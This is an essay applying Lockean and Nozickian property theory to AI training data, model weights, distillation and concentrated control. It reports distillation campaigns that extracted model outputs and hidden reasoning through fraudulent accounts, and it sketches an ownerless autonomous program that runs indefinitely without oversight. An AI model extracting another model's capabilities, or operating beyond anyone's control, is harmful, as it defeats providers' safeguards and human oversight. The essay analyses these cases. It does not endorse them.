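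According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions in robots.txt files covered almost none of the text in widely used training collections in April 2023. A year later they covered over 5% of it, and over a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites. Fletcher (2024), in *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?*, found that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries were already blocking OpenAI by the end of 2023, and that none of the sites he examined reversed a block that year. By January 2026, 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*. The two samples differ, so growth may not explain the whole gap between 48% and 79%.

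Most other websites still don't object. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that very few opted out of AI training. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the files of 569 start-ups in the same month for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. These start-ups mostly want AI systems to find them, and the researchers run a company that measures how visible firms are in AI answers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* covers the 10,000 most popular sites.

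| Sites | Date | Share that refuse AI training crawlers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | January 2026 | 79% block at least one | Tobitt |
| 6,368 of the 10,000 most popular sites | November 2026 | 17.8% block Common Crawl; 16.8% block GPTBot | AnswerIndex |
| 569 start-up sites | October 2026 | 3.2% block at least one | Mehri and colleagues |
| 3.4 million sites in five countries | October 2026 | From 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) | Lawenda |

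The figures for popular sites may be too low because AnswerIndex left out another 715 of the 10,000 sites, which blocked it from reading the file. The figures barely changed between 19 and 25 November, but six days is too short to show whether growth has stopped. Mehri and colleagues cite earlier research that found a surge followed by slower growth.

Many of these refusals are software defaults rather than choices by the people who run the sites. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs to a default set by one e-commerce platform, Shoptet. The line refusing AI training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, apparently because of a single software release. Where owners have to switch on such a setting themselves, at most 2.1% do. So a platform can close thousands of sites to AI training in a few weeks, and could presumably reopen them just as quickly.

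*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers got less traffic than they would have otherwise. Some publishers sell access instead. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and others allowed crawlers from OpenAI, with which they had licensing agreements, but blocked those of its rivals.

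### Did the first collectors leave "as good"?

A developer who starts collecting web pages today is less disadvantaged relative to one who did so in 2020 than the figures might suggest, because Common Crawl has kept a public archive since 2008. Its older parts often still include sites that now block its crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational text taken from the archive, and found that more than 20% of what it had gathered before 2024 came from sites that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl from those same pages. The newcomer can still download that text, but if he leaves it out to respect the sites' later wishes, he will have less than the company that trained on it before anyone objected.

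The early developer faces the same blocks as newcomers on new pages, except where it has paid for a licence. It can afford more licences than most newcomers, and it can train on its own users' chats. The lost text also seems to be mainly good journalism. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of text from highly factual news sources in a larger collection, FineWeb, fell from 0.46% in its 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025. They found no such decline in educational quality, with the share of text meeting the standard for FineWeb-Edu rising from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

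The first collectors may not have caused the newcomer's loss. Suppose a few people pick apples in an orchard whose owner doesn't mind, and then start selling them by the truckload. The owner puts up a fence, and the next visitor has to pay for apples, though there are as many as ever. On the strictest reading of Locke's condition, the first pickers failed to leave as much as they found, since they found free access as well as apples. Nozick's version depends on whether the taking made others worse off by depriving them of the use of a thing. The pickers' conduct led to the fence, but the owner chose to build it and had the right to do so.

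The newcomer's complaint also depends on whether the early copying was permissible. If developers needed the creators' consent and didn't get it, the newcomer has lost only a chance to do the same wrong. He can object that his rivals have kept an advantage they shouldn't have, but the creators have the main claim. If the copying was permissible, the newcomer has lost something he could properly have used. But being early would then justify only the copies the early developers hold, and give them no say over whether he may make his own.

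People with quite different interests worry that limits on training data would favour large companies. Perault (2026) argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that restricting access to public information would put start-ups at a disadvantage and concentrate the AI market. He writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would gain from free access. Noroozian and colleagues, who include staff of Wikimedia and of public archives, also fear that only a few big companies will be able to pay for good data. They want standards that would let a site refuse AI training without blocking researchers and web archives.

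Licences that any developer can buy at a similar price would let a newcomer catch up and would pay the people who own the material. An exclusive licence would be much harder to defend. If one company paid every major newspaper to refuse its competitors, it would be like the trader who buys all five waterholes. Nozick's condition would limit its rights if others could no longer get anything comparable.

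## Does making a model give a right to its weights?

A developer has a better claim to its weights than to the text it trained on, because nobody had those numbers before the training run. Locke had to explain why a farmer who works a field should get the field itself, which was there before him. A developer can make the simpler argument that people own the new things they make.

### Owning what one makes

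Adam Mossoff, an American law professor, defended intellectual property in roughly this way in *Saving Locke from Marx* (2012). He argued that critics take Locke's remarks about mixing labour with things too literally. On his reading, labour means productive work, in which people use their reason to make something valuable for human life, so novelists and inventors labour as much as farmers do. Locke did accept that authors could own something. In the 1690s he attacked the London booksellers' monopoly over ancient texts, but he thought property in a living author's book might reasonably last fifty or seventy years after its first printing or the author's death.

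Weights fit this reading well. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights start as random numbers, which training then changes. The random numbers are worthless, so nearly all the value of the finished file comes from what people did to it.

The philosopher Adam Moore has developed a similar argument since *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property* (1997). In one of his examples, a cook works for weeks on a recipe for spicy noodles and keeps it in his head. Moore thinks the cook has at least some claim to control the recipe. If a diner wants to buy it, he may sell it on condition that she tells nobody else, and she is free to refuse and eat something different. The argument has roughly four steps:

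1. Someone who creates a new intangible thing has a weak claim to control it.
2. The claim becomes a right if his control leaves nobody worse off than they were just before.
3. Keeping a new creation private, or sharing it on conditions, often leaves nobody worse off in this way.
4. So creators often have a right to control what they create.

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers is in much the same position as the cook. Its rivals still have the models they had before, though a very powerful model might make them worse off in other ways.

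The main reply is that creating value doesn't by itself give anyone a right to exclude others from it. A woman who plants a front garden may raise the price of every house in the street, but she has no right to charge her neighbours for it. Edwin Hettinger argued in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989) that even when a creator deserves a reward, it could be a fee or a prize rather than a property right. He also thought it hard to justify excluding people from something everyone could use at once.

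Moore answers that people may have no right to a thing even when their using it would take nothing away from its holder. For example, nobody may read a stranger's bank statements merely because the stranger would still have them afterwards. That is true, but the stranger's right comes from his privacy, and he would have it even if he had never worked. A developer may also have good reasons to keep its weights private, but if they resemble the stranger's reasons, its right doesn't come from its labour.

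The argument from making is also limited in scope, because it gives a developer at most a right over the particular weights it produced, and perhaps over copies of them. If two laboratories separately train models that can do the same things, each has made its own weights, so neither can use the argument to shut the other down or to claim a right to be the only company with a model that good.

### Whose work is in the weights?

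Many people help to make a model, and most of them have sold their share. Engineers work for a salary under contracts that give the results to the company. Chip makers and power companies have been paid. Developers also hire people to write and grade examples, often for very little. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, cite public estimates of $1 to $50 an hour. These workers may have a complaint about their wages, but they agreed that someone else would own what they made.

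Most of the people who wrote the training text made no such agreement. Kandpal and Raffel, two computer scientists, say they know of no compensation for the people who wrote text that developers collected from the open web. They set out to estimate what that writing would have cost.

They asked how much a developer would have to pay people to write the same amount of text from scratch. To keep the answer low, they assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, which is slow typing but leaves no time to think. They also assumed a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

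cost = number of words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

This comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.1 billion per trillion. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150, and the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. Its publisher actually spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing.

Kandpal and Raffel then compared what the text would have cost with the cost of training for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Training costs covered hardware and electricity, and for some models staff salaries. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. They summarise the gap as 10 to 1,000 times. Their figure for GPT-4 is 300, but their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000, which is outside that range. They also looked at ten organisations that had recently trained large models. For eight of them, the text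 would have cost more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and for three it would have cost more than all of it.

The estimate is a good answer to anyone who thinks the developer did nearly all the work, but it is less clear how much it tells us about what the writers deserve. If twenty developers train on the same trillion words, each of them would owe the full $2.1 billion under this method, although people wrote the words only once. Readers of the *Britannica* don't each owe the full $32 million it cost to produce. The ratios are also an odd measure of the writers' share, because they double if an engineer halves the cost of a training run, even though the writers have done no more work. And the method gives the same value to a page of spam as to a page of a good textbook, because it counts only words.

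Individuals would also get tiny sums, such as about $4 for a 2,000-word blog post. Many writers who object to AI training would presumably still object after being paid this amount.

But these doubts also apply to developers. A company that defends its right to a model by pointing to the billion dollars it spent is appealing to what it put in, as the writers would be. If the work of writing the text doesn't give the writers a right over the model, the money spent on training can't by itself give the developer a right to stop others from copying it.

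A developer could instead argue that its staff intended to build a model, while the blogger was trying to explain how to fix a bicycle. On Mossoff's reading this difference matters, because productive work aims at a result. It seems a fair reason to treat the developer as the maker and the writers as something like suppliers. But suppliers normally expect payment, which is roughly what Kandpal and Raffel are asking for.

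### What the law protects

Copyright law gives little support to a claim based on effort. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from a telephone company's directory. The US Supreme Court held that the work of gathering the names and numbers did not give the company a copyright in them, because arranging them alphabetically took no creativity.

Henderson and Lemley, who study computer science and law, think weights probably fall outside copyright as well. The numbers are functional, rather like the steps of a procedure, and copyright doesn't cover procedures. The case for copyright is also weaker because a program sets the numbers. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) leaves open whether choosing the data and settings is enough to make someone an author.

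European Union law gives a special right to whoever makes a substantial investment in a database, even if the database isn't original. Franceschelli and his co-authors argue that weights could qualify as a database of numbers. This right comes closer to rewarding labour than copyright does. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a dispute over lists of racehorses, that the right protects investment in gathering existing material, not in creating new data. Because weights are new, this ruling would count against the developer, even though creating something new strengthens its philosophical claim. It is also doubtful that a single weight is informative on its own, as a database entry should be.

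Trade secrecy is probably a developer's best protection. Under American federal law, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law forbids people to get the secret by theft, bribery or deception, but they may discover it independently or work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully. A company that publishes its weights gives up the secret and has to rely on whatever licence it attached to them.

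The law therefore treats the developer much as Moore treats the cook. The developer can keep its file to itself and take legal action against anyone who steals it, but it can't stop a rival from making an equally good model. Its right covers only certain ways of getting the weights, so it is weaker than ownership of the numbers that holds against everyone.

### Do the weights contain other people's work?

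If a model's weights contained copies of its training text, the developer could hardly say that everything in them was new. Franceschelli and colleagues argue that training is a kind of compression, in which the weights become a reduced version of the training data. They tested Meta's Llama 3 on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in 1957 to be grammatical but meaningless. After the first word, the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each later word a probability above 0.9. Normal English usage would not make those words likely, so the model must have memorised the sentence.

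The model can't have memorised everything this way. Its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold about 1.1 trillion bits. Its training data had more than 15 trillion tokens, and storing them at 17 bits per token would take about 255 trillion bits, over 200 times as many. Famous sentences, which appear on thousands of pages, are much more likely to be memorised than an ordinary forum post.

Two courts considered the question in November 2025. In the first case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held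 that these weights were not one because they had never stored or contained Getty's pictures. Getty later got permission to appeal on this point.

A week later a court in Munich reached the opposite result on different facts. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT produced nearly word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI said that its models store no particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that this was a copy under German law. It also held that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover such memorisation. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

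These rulings can be reconciled. The English judge found no stored pictures, while the German judges had lyrics that the model had reproduced. If both courts were right, whether a model contains copies depends on the model and the work. Even in Munich, the songwriters didn't become part owners of the model. Their claim covered nine songs, and a developer might meet it by paying for the songs or by training a model that can't reproduce them.

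### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The usual method is to send an existing model many questions, record its answers, and train a new model to answer in the same way. In 2023, Stanford researchers used this method to build a small model called Alpaca, starting from weights that Meta had made available and training on answers from an OpenAI model. Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

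This makes distillation a good test of the labour argument. The distiller never accesses the original weights, which stay on the developer's servers and work as well as before. He trains a different set of weights himself. If making new weights gives someone a right to them, the distiller seems to have a right to the ones he trained.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It alleged more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic stated its conclusions "with high confidence" and described in general terms the kinds of evidence it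 had used.

OpenAI reported a similar campaign in September. According to *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators were trying to get the model's "protected reasoning", the record a model makes while working through a task, most of which users don't see. They didn't break into a database. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users over two days in July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. OpenAI said people working for Moonshot AI were behind a core part of the activity, but Johnson points out that OpenAI published no evidence for this.

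The American government has sided with the developers. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities of "exploiting American expertise and innovation", as reported in PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique. But it names six Chinese companies that it says used distillation to extract proprietary capabilities in breach of American companies' terms, and it calls distillation the core of their strategy. Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the results "stolen intelligence".

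It is hard to tell how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which supports a firm American response, said in the spring that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. The September advisory argues mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after that period. This mistake doesn't mean the accusation is false.

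In April, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, put them on a public list, and allow but not require the president to impose sanctions. The version a congressman offered as an amendment in June opens by referring to models "owned by United States private sector companies" (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The bill thus treats the companies as owners of their models, though Henderson and Lemley find that ownership doubtful. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American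 measures as technology controls motivated by unease about China's progress.

### Can developers object to what they did themselves?

OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American laboratories had developed, Computer Weekly reported. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, similarly objects that distillation lets foreign competitors benefit from American research without a comparable investment, although she also wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Both are making the labour argument, which many people find hard to accept from AI developers. Henderson and Lemley observe that the developers trained their own models on material they had scraped from others. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* added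 "yes, you read that right" to its report that the two companies were complaining about data theft.

The complaint raises a serious difficulty for the developer. If making something valuable gives its maker a right to stop others from training on it, then novelists and programmers had that right first, and developers ignored it. If it gives no such right, developers can't claim one against distillers. Either way, a developer that trained on unlicensed text has a weak case if it relies on its own hard work.

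One answer is that the two kinds of copying have different results. A developer turns novels into something quite unlike a novel, while a distiller turns one chatbot into another and sells it to the same customers. This distinction has some merit, but it applies less well to illustrators or people who answered programming questions, since models now compete with them directly. Losing customers to a better or cheaper product also doesn't normally violate anyone's property rights.

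The developer has better answers than an appeal to its labour, and the first is that its customers agreed to terms. Henderson and Lemley list bans on training competing models in the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several others, whereas most people who put pages on the web set no conditions. A customer who agrees to such a ban and then trains a competing model has broken a promise, even if everyone else was free to do the same.

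But a promise binds only the person who made it, so a stranger who trains on model answers that a customer posted on a public website has broken no agreement. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that courts would always enforce the bans. American courts sometimes refuse to let a contract forbid copying that copyright law allows, and some of these terms might break competition law. When they wrote in 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. They also note that some companies give users whatever rights exist in the outputs, yet oddly forbid them to train competing models on those outputs.

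Whether customers had much choice matters too. Moore's diner could refuse the cook's conditions and eat elsewhere, which is part of why those conditions seem fair. A start-up that refuses one developer's ban on competing will find a similar ban at most of the others, though it may find better terms among open-weight models. Meta had a ban for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3.1, asking only that the names of models trained using it begin with "Llama".

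The second answer is that the distillers lied. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got in through fraudulent accounts. This seems to be the strongest complaint, because lying to get a service is wrong whether or not the provider owns what he provides. A man who gets into a private library under a false name has wronged the librarian even if every book there is in the public domain. The librarian can throw him out and demand the price of a membership, but it doesn't follow that the library owns what he learned there or the book he goes on to write. Some developers trained their own models on pirated books, so a similar complaint applies to them.

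The third answer is about safety. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread to people who would use them to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. It also says that distillation undermines export controls by giving Chinese companies what the controls were meant to keep from them. In November OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* likewise presented the practice as a safety issue. If these dangers are real, they may well justify stopping a distiller who broke no promise and told no lies. But they would equally justify stopping a company that had trained an unsafe model by itself, or the original developer if it removed its own safeguards. The safety argument therefore supports a rule for everyone's dangerous models rather than a right for the first company to build one.

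The charge of inconsistency shows that developers can't consistently defend their own training while condemning distillation, but it doesn't show that distillation is innocent. Both developers and distillers may have wronged somebody. Franceschelli and colleagues hold that a model's outputs still derive from the works in its training data, and that so does any model trained on those outputs. If so, a novelist with a good complaint against the developer would also have one against the distiller, who couldn't defend himself by saying that he had only copied a machine.

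### When nobody owns the model

All of these disputes involve somebody who claims to have made the model. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) considers what should happen if nobody can tell who made it. He imagines a program that writes a newsletter, emails it to subscribers, collects their payments and pays for its own servers. If the records of its owner disappeared, it could carry on indefinitely. Fagan worries in particular that nobody would pay tax on the program's income, so it could undercut competitors whose owners do. People might also deliberately cut their connection to such programs to get this advantage.

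If someone can trace an AI system to its originator, Fagan would give it to the originator by accession, the old rule that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns her calf. If nobody can trace it but it runs on a server that only one person or firm uses, he would give it to that user. If it runs in the cloud, on machines that a company such as Microsoft rents to many customers, he would give it to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody, a rule he adapts from Gaius's rule about wild animals. If a system is more trouble than it is worth, the government or a charity could pay a bounty to whoever captures it.

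This is one of the few proposals to apply first possession directly to AI. It has little to do with rewarding labour, since the new owner may have had no part in making the system. Fagan wants the system to have an owner who will look after it, improve it and pay the tax. Hume similarly favoured the first possessor because leaving a thing without an owner would cause trouble.

The rule of capture is harder to apply to software than to a fox, however, because a program can exist in several copies. Two companies might each take custody of one in good faith while a third copy carries on as before. The rule also gives people a reason to break into systems and say afterwards that the systems seemed to have no owner. Roman lawyers had a similar problem with tame deer that wandered off into the woods. They held that a deer remained its owner's property as long as it kept the habit of coming back.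 A court applying Fagan's rule would need a comparable test, such as whether the program still sends money to anyone.

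## Does concentrated control of AI leave enough for others?

Even if a developer rightfully owns its chips and weights, Nozick's proviso could limit what it may do with them, as it limits the owner of the only waterhole in a desert. Whether the proviso does so depends largely on which of Nozick's examples a leading developer most resembles.

### The medical researcher and the waterhole

A developer will probably compare itself to Nozick's medical researcher, who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can get. The developer made new weights from text that others can still copy. Without its work, other people wouldn't have the model, so it seems to take nothing from them when it charges a high price or refuses to sell.

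A critic can reply that advanced chips and grid connections are often scarce already, whereas Nozick cleared the researcher because her purchases "didn't make those chemicals scarce". If a developer reserves so many chips that a university can't train a model it would otherwise have trained, the university is more like a traveller who finds the water already claimed. One company's order takes nothing from anyone when chip factories have spare capacity, but it may leave others without chips when the factories have promised all their output for the next two years. A developer could therefore pass Nozick's test one year and fail it the next without changing its behaviour, like the man whose waterhole becomes the last one because the others dried up.

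People can also come to depend on something they once did without. In *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, the legal scholar Gordon (1993) imagined an inventor who makes a healthy enzyme from common materials. Someone adds the enzyme to the drinking water, and some people who drink it can no longer digest carbohydrates without the enzyme. Food and the enzyme's ingredients are as plentiful as before, but these people will starve if the inventor forbids others to make the enzyme. Gordon concluded that an inventor who has changed people's position can't then refuse them what they now need to survive.

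Suppose a hospital employs ten people to keep its patient records. It starts using an AI model, and five years later only two of them are left. While the model is available, the hospital is better off than before. If the developer then withdraws it, the hospital is worse off than if nobody had built the model, because it would then still have ten trained people.

The developer could answer that the hospital chose to rely on the model. That is a fair reply to the managers but not to the patients, who had no say. Some people who do choose have few real options. Gordon's example is a mathematician who can hardly contribute anything important if she is allowed only Roman numerals after Arabic ones arrive. A programmer whose competitors all use AI may be in a similar position.

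Dependence seems to justify limits on how a developer may withdraw a model or raise its price, but not a duty to give the model away. Two years' notice, for instance, would let the hospital train new staff. The case for any limit is much weaker if the hospital can switch to another model that is nearly as good.

### Are there other waterholes?

Open-weight models are the obvious alternatives. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

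Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, some with private questions. Developers are less likely to have trained on private questions, so those tests are probably the better guide.

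| Measure | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon Ergo) | Raschka |
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Computer security | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Nine public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

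Whether this is "enough, and as good" depends on what someone wants to do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. It found that the best open model trailed the leader by three points on one index and cost 60% as much. An open model is surely enough for somebody who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it may not be enough for a company trying to find a flaw in its software before an attacker with a better model does. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

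The leading developers deserve little credit for these alternatives. Other companies made the open-weight models and chose to publish them, and they could stop. Governments could also stop them, and Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. But Nozick's condition depends on whether other people can get water, not on whether the owner of the waterhole digs wells for them, and for now most people can get access to AI.

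Users of open models can't necessarily make their own, though. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of the training data, so a university can run and adapt these models but can't rebuild them. The largest ones also need expensive servers, which most users would have to rent.

### Models that outsiders can't use

These figures may understate the gaps, because they compare open models only with the closed models that companies have released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones. The report, which draws on more than two dozen sources, also says that people at the companies are debating whether to keep future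 frontier models for internal use only.

Concentrated control of AI doesn't seem, at first, to break Nozick's condition. A researcher who keeps a new drug in her laboratory leaves no one worse off. Outsiders may even gain from a model they can't use. If a company used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof, anyone could use the result.

But a company can use such a model to improve its next one, or to enter other industries. Nozick wouldn't count the losses of firms it beat in fair competition. Under Gordon's version, some of these losses might count, since she thinks later creators must remain as able to use the common stock of knowledge as they would have been without the invention. If only two companies could do serious mathematics, every other mathematician would still have the same libraries but could do much less with them.

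Mills mentions a compromise in which companies sell products for science, mathematics and business while keeping the most capable models to themselves. Outsiders would get many of the benefits, but only those the companies chose to sell.

Companies say they hold models back because the models may be dangerous. That is a good reason if it is true, because withholding something harmful deprives nobody of anything useful. The reason is weaker if the company keeps using the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use may still be safer than release, just as a laboratory can study a virus that nobody should release. But unless someone independent can check, outsiders can't tell whether safety is the real reason or an excuse for keeping an advantage.

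### Compared with what?

Whether anyone is worse off also depends on the baseline. One could compare people's present position with their position in a world without advanced AI, one where others built similar AI somewhat later, or one where AI developed under shared control.

Nozick's treatment of the researcher supports comparing people's situation with a world without advanced AI, since the drug wouldn't exist without her. Most people who use the models willingly are probably better off by this standard, but developers can meet it very easily. Cohen objects, according to Mises Wire, that Nozick's condition would let one person control all the property in a society if everyone else were slightly better off than they would be with no private property.

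Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, gives another reason to doubt such broad comparisons. In Spafford's example, a nurse hides a small metal sphere in a patient's chest during a life-saving operation. The patient is better off than she would have been without the operation, but that doesn't justify what the nurse did, because the patient could have had the operation without the sphere. Similarly, a developer can't justify buying up chips to keep them from rivals by pointing to AI's benefits to medicine. It would have to show that the purchase itself left people no worse off.

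Spafford therefore compares the present with how things would be if the person who took the thing had never existed. If a leading AI developer had never existed, others would probably have built similar AI a little later. Nozick made a similar comparison when he suggested that a patent should last about as long as others would have taken to discover the invention independently.

Suppose a model is worth 12 a year to a user, and others would have built one as good three months later. The developer can then take credit only for the gain of 3 from those three months. Suppose the developer also controls chips that its rivals need, and the lack of competition leaves the user worse off by 2 a year after that. These losses cancel the gain after another 18 months, and from then on the user is worse off overall than if the developer had never existed.

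According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score, but this is only a rough guide to how long others would have taken without the leader. They might have needed longer, because followers learn from the leader and sometimes distil its models. They might also have needed less time, since the leader's closest rivals are other closed developers. Nozick worried that once people know of an invention, they usually won't try to reinvent it, so nobody can observe how long they would have needed. AI companies do try to match a new model, which gives some evidence, but they already know it can be done.

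Left-libertarians and believers in joint ownership have reason to compare the present control of AI with shared control. But left-libertarians, as Fried (2015) describes them, let people own the products of their labour, so they could more easily defend a shared claim to minerals and energy than one to engineers' work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes reforms that would treat AI itself as a commons.

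Shared control could take several forms. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a public trust that would hold important training data, including text from the internet and human feedback, and control developers' access to it. The trust would check that those who joined followed its rules.

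Compared with such arrangements, concentrated control probably leaves many people with less money and less say. But a shared project might have moved more slowly. If it had taken ten years longer to produce a useful medical model, some patients would have died waiting, and those patients, at least, are better off under concentrated control. Anyone who denies, as Nozick did, that the resources were shared to begin with will also reject the comparison.

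### The translator and the patient

These comparisons can give different results for different people. Suppose that in one year AI lowers a translator's wages by 40, saves her 15 through cheaper services, and gives a patient better treatment that the patient values at 30. Compared with a world without advanced AI, the translator is 25 worse off and the patient is 30 better off, a combined gain of 5.

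This would satisfy the proviso if it concerned only the total, but Gordon argues that it must be met for each individual. Locke gave every person a right to use the common, and she thinks he wouldn't have let one person's gain make up for another's loss. She adds that if the general benefits of a market economy were enough to satisfy the proviso, practically nothing could violate it.

Cohen illustrates Nozick's version with a man who encloses a common beach, picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day. The enclosure meets Nozick's condition if every bather would rather pay that price for a clean beach than use the old one for free. But if one bather doesn't mind litter and would rather keep her dollar, the man has to compensate her, for instance by letting her in free.

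The translator's loss is different because nobody has shut her out of anything. Her customers found a cheaper supplier, and Nozick didn't count losses from competition. Even if every developer published its weights, her customers would still use AI and she would still lose the 40. But if more competition among developers would have saved her 20 on services instead of 15, their concentrated control costs her 5. So on Nozick's theory her complaint is much smaller than her net loss of 25 suggests, although a theory that looks at people's overall welfare would count the full 25.

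Her position also changes with the baseline. If others would have built similar AI six months later, she would have kept her old income for only half the year. To compare this with shared control, suppose a shared project would have paid her 30 from its profits but been slightly slower, so that the patient gained 25 instead of 30.

| Compared with | Translator | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 25 worse off | 30 better off |
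| Similar AI six months later | 12.5 worse off | 15 better off |
| Shared control | 30 worse off | 5 better off |

A developer can use the six-month comparison to deny responsibility for half of the translator's loss, because somebody else would soon have caused it. It must then also give up half the credit for the patient's recovery.

If the translator's losses count, paying her 25 would bring her back to where she was and satisfy the condition. The winners could afford this, since there is a total gain of 5, but the condition isn't met until somebody pays. Nozick put this duty on the person who takes the thing, so the developer would have to pay, not the patient. He also limited who could claim compensation. The French socialist Fourier had argued that civilisation owes everyone a guaranteed minimum because it took away old freedoms such as pasture and hunting. Nozick answered that it owes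 compensation only to those for whom it was a net loss, if there are any.

Money can't make up for every loss. Gordon thinks little could compensate someone for losing freedom of expression, and the translator may have valued her work for more than the wages. Where the benefit is money, Gordon suggests charging users no more than they gain. If the invention of the symphony had made every composer $100 richer, its inventor could charge each of them up to $100 for using the form without leaving anyone worse off. Similarly, if a translator earns an extra $10 by using a developer's model, the developer could charge at most $10. Gordon admits that working out each user's benefit would be difficult and expensive.

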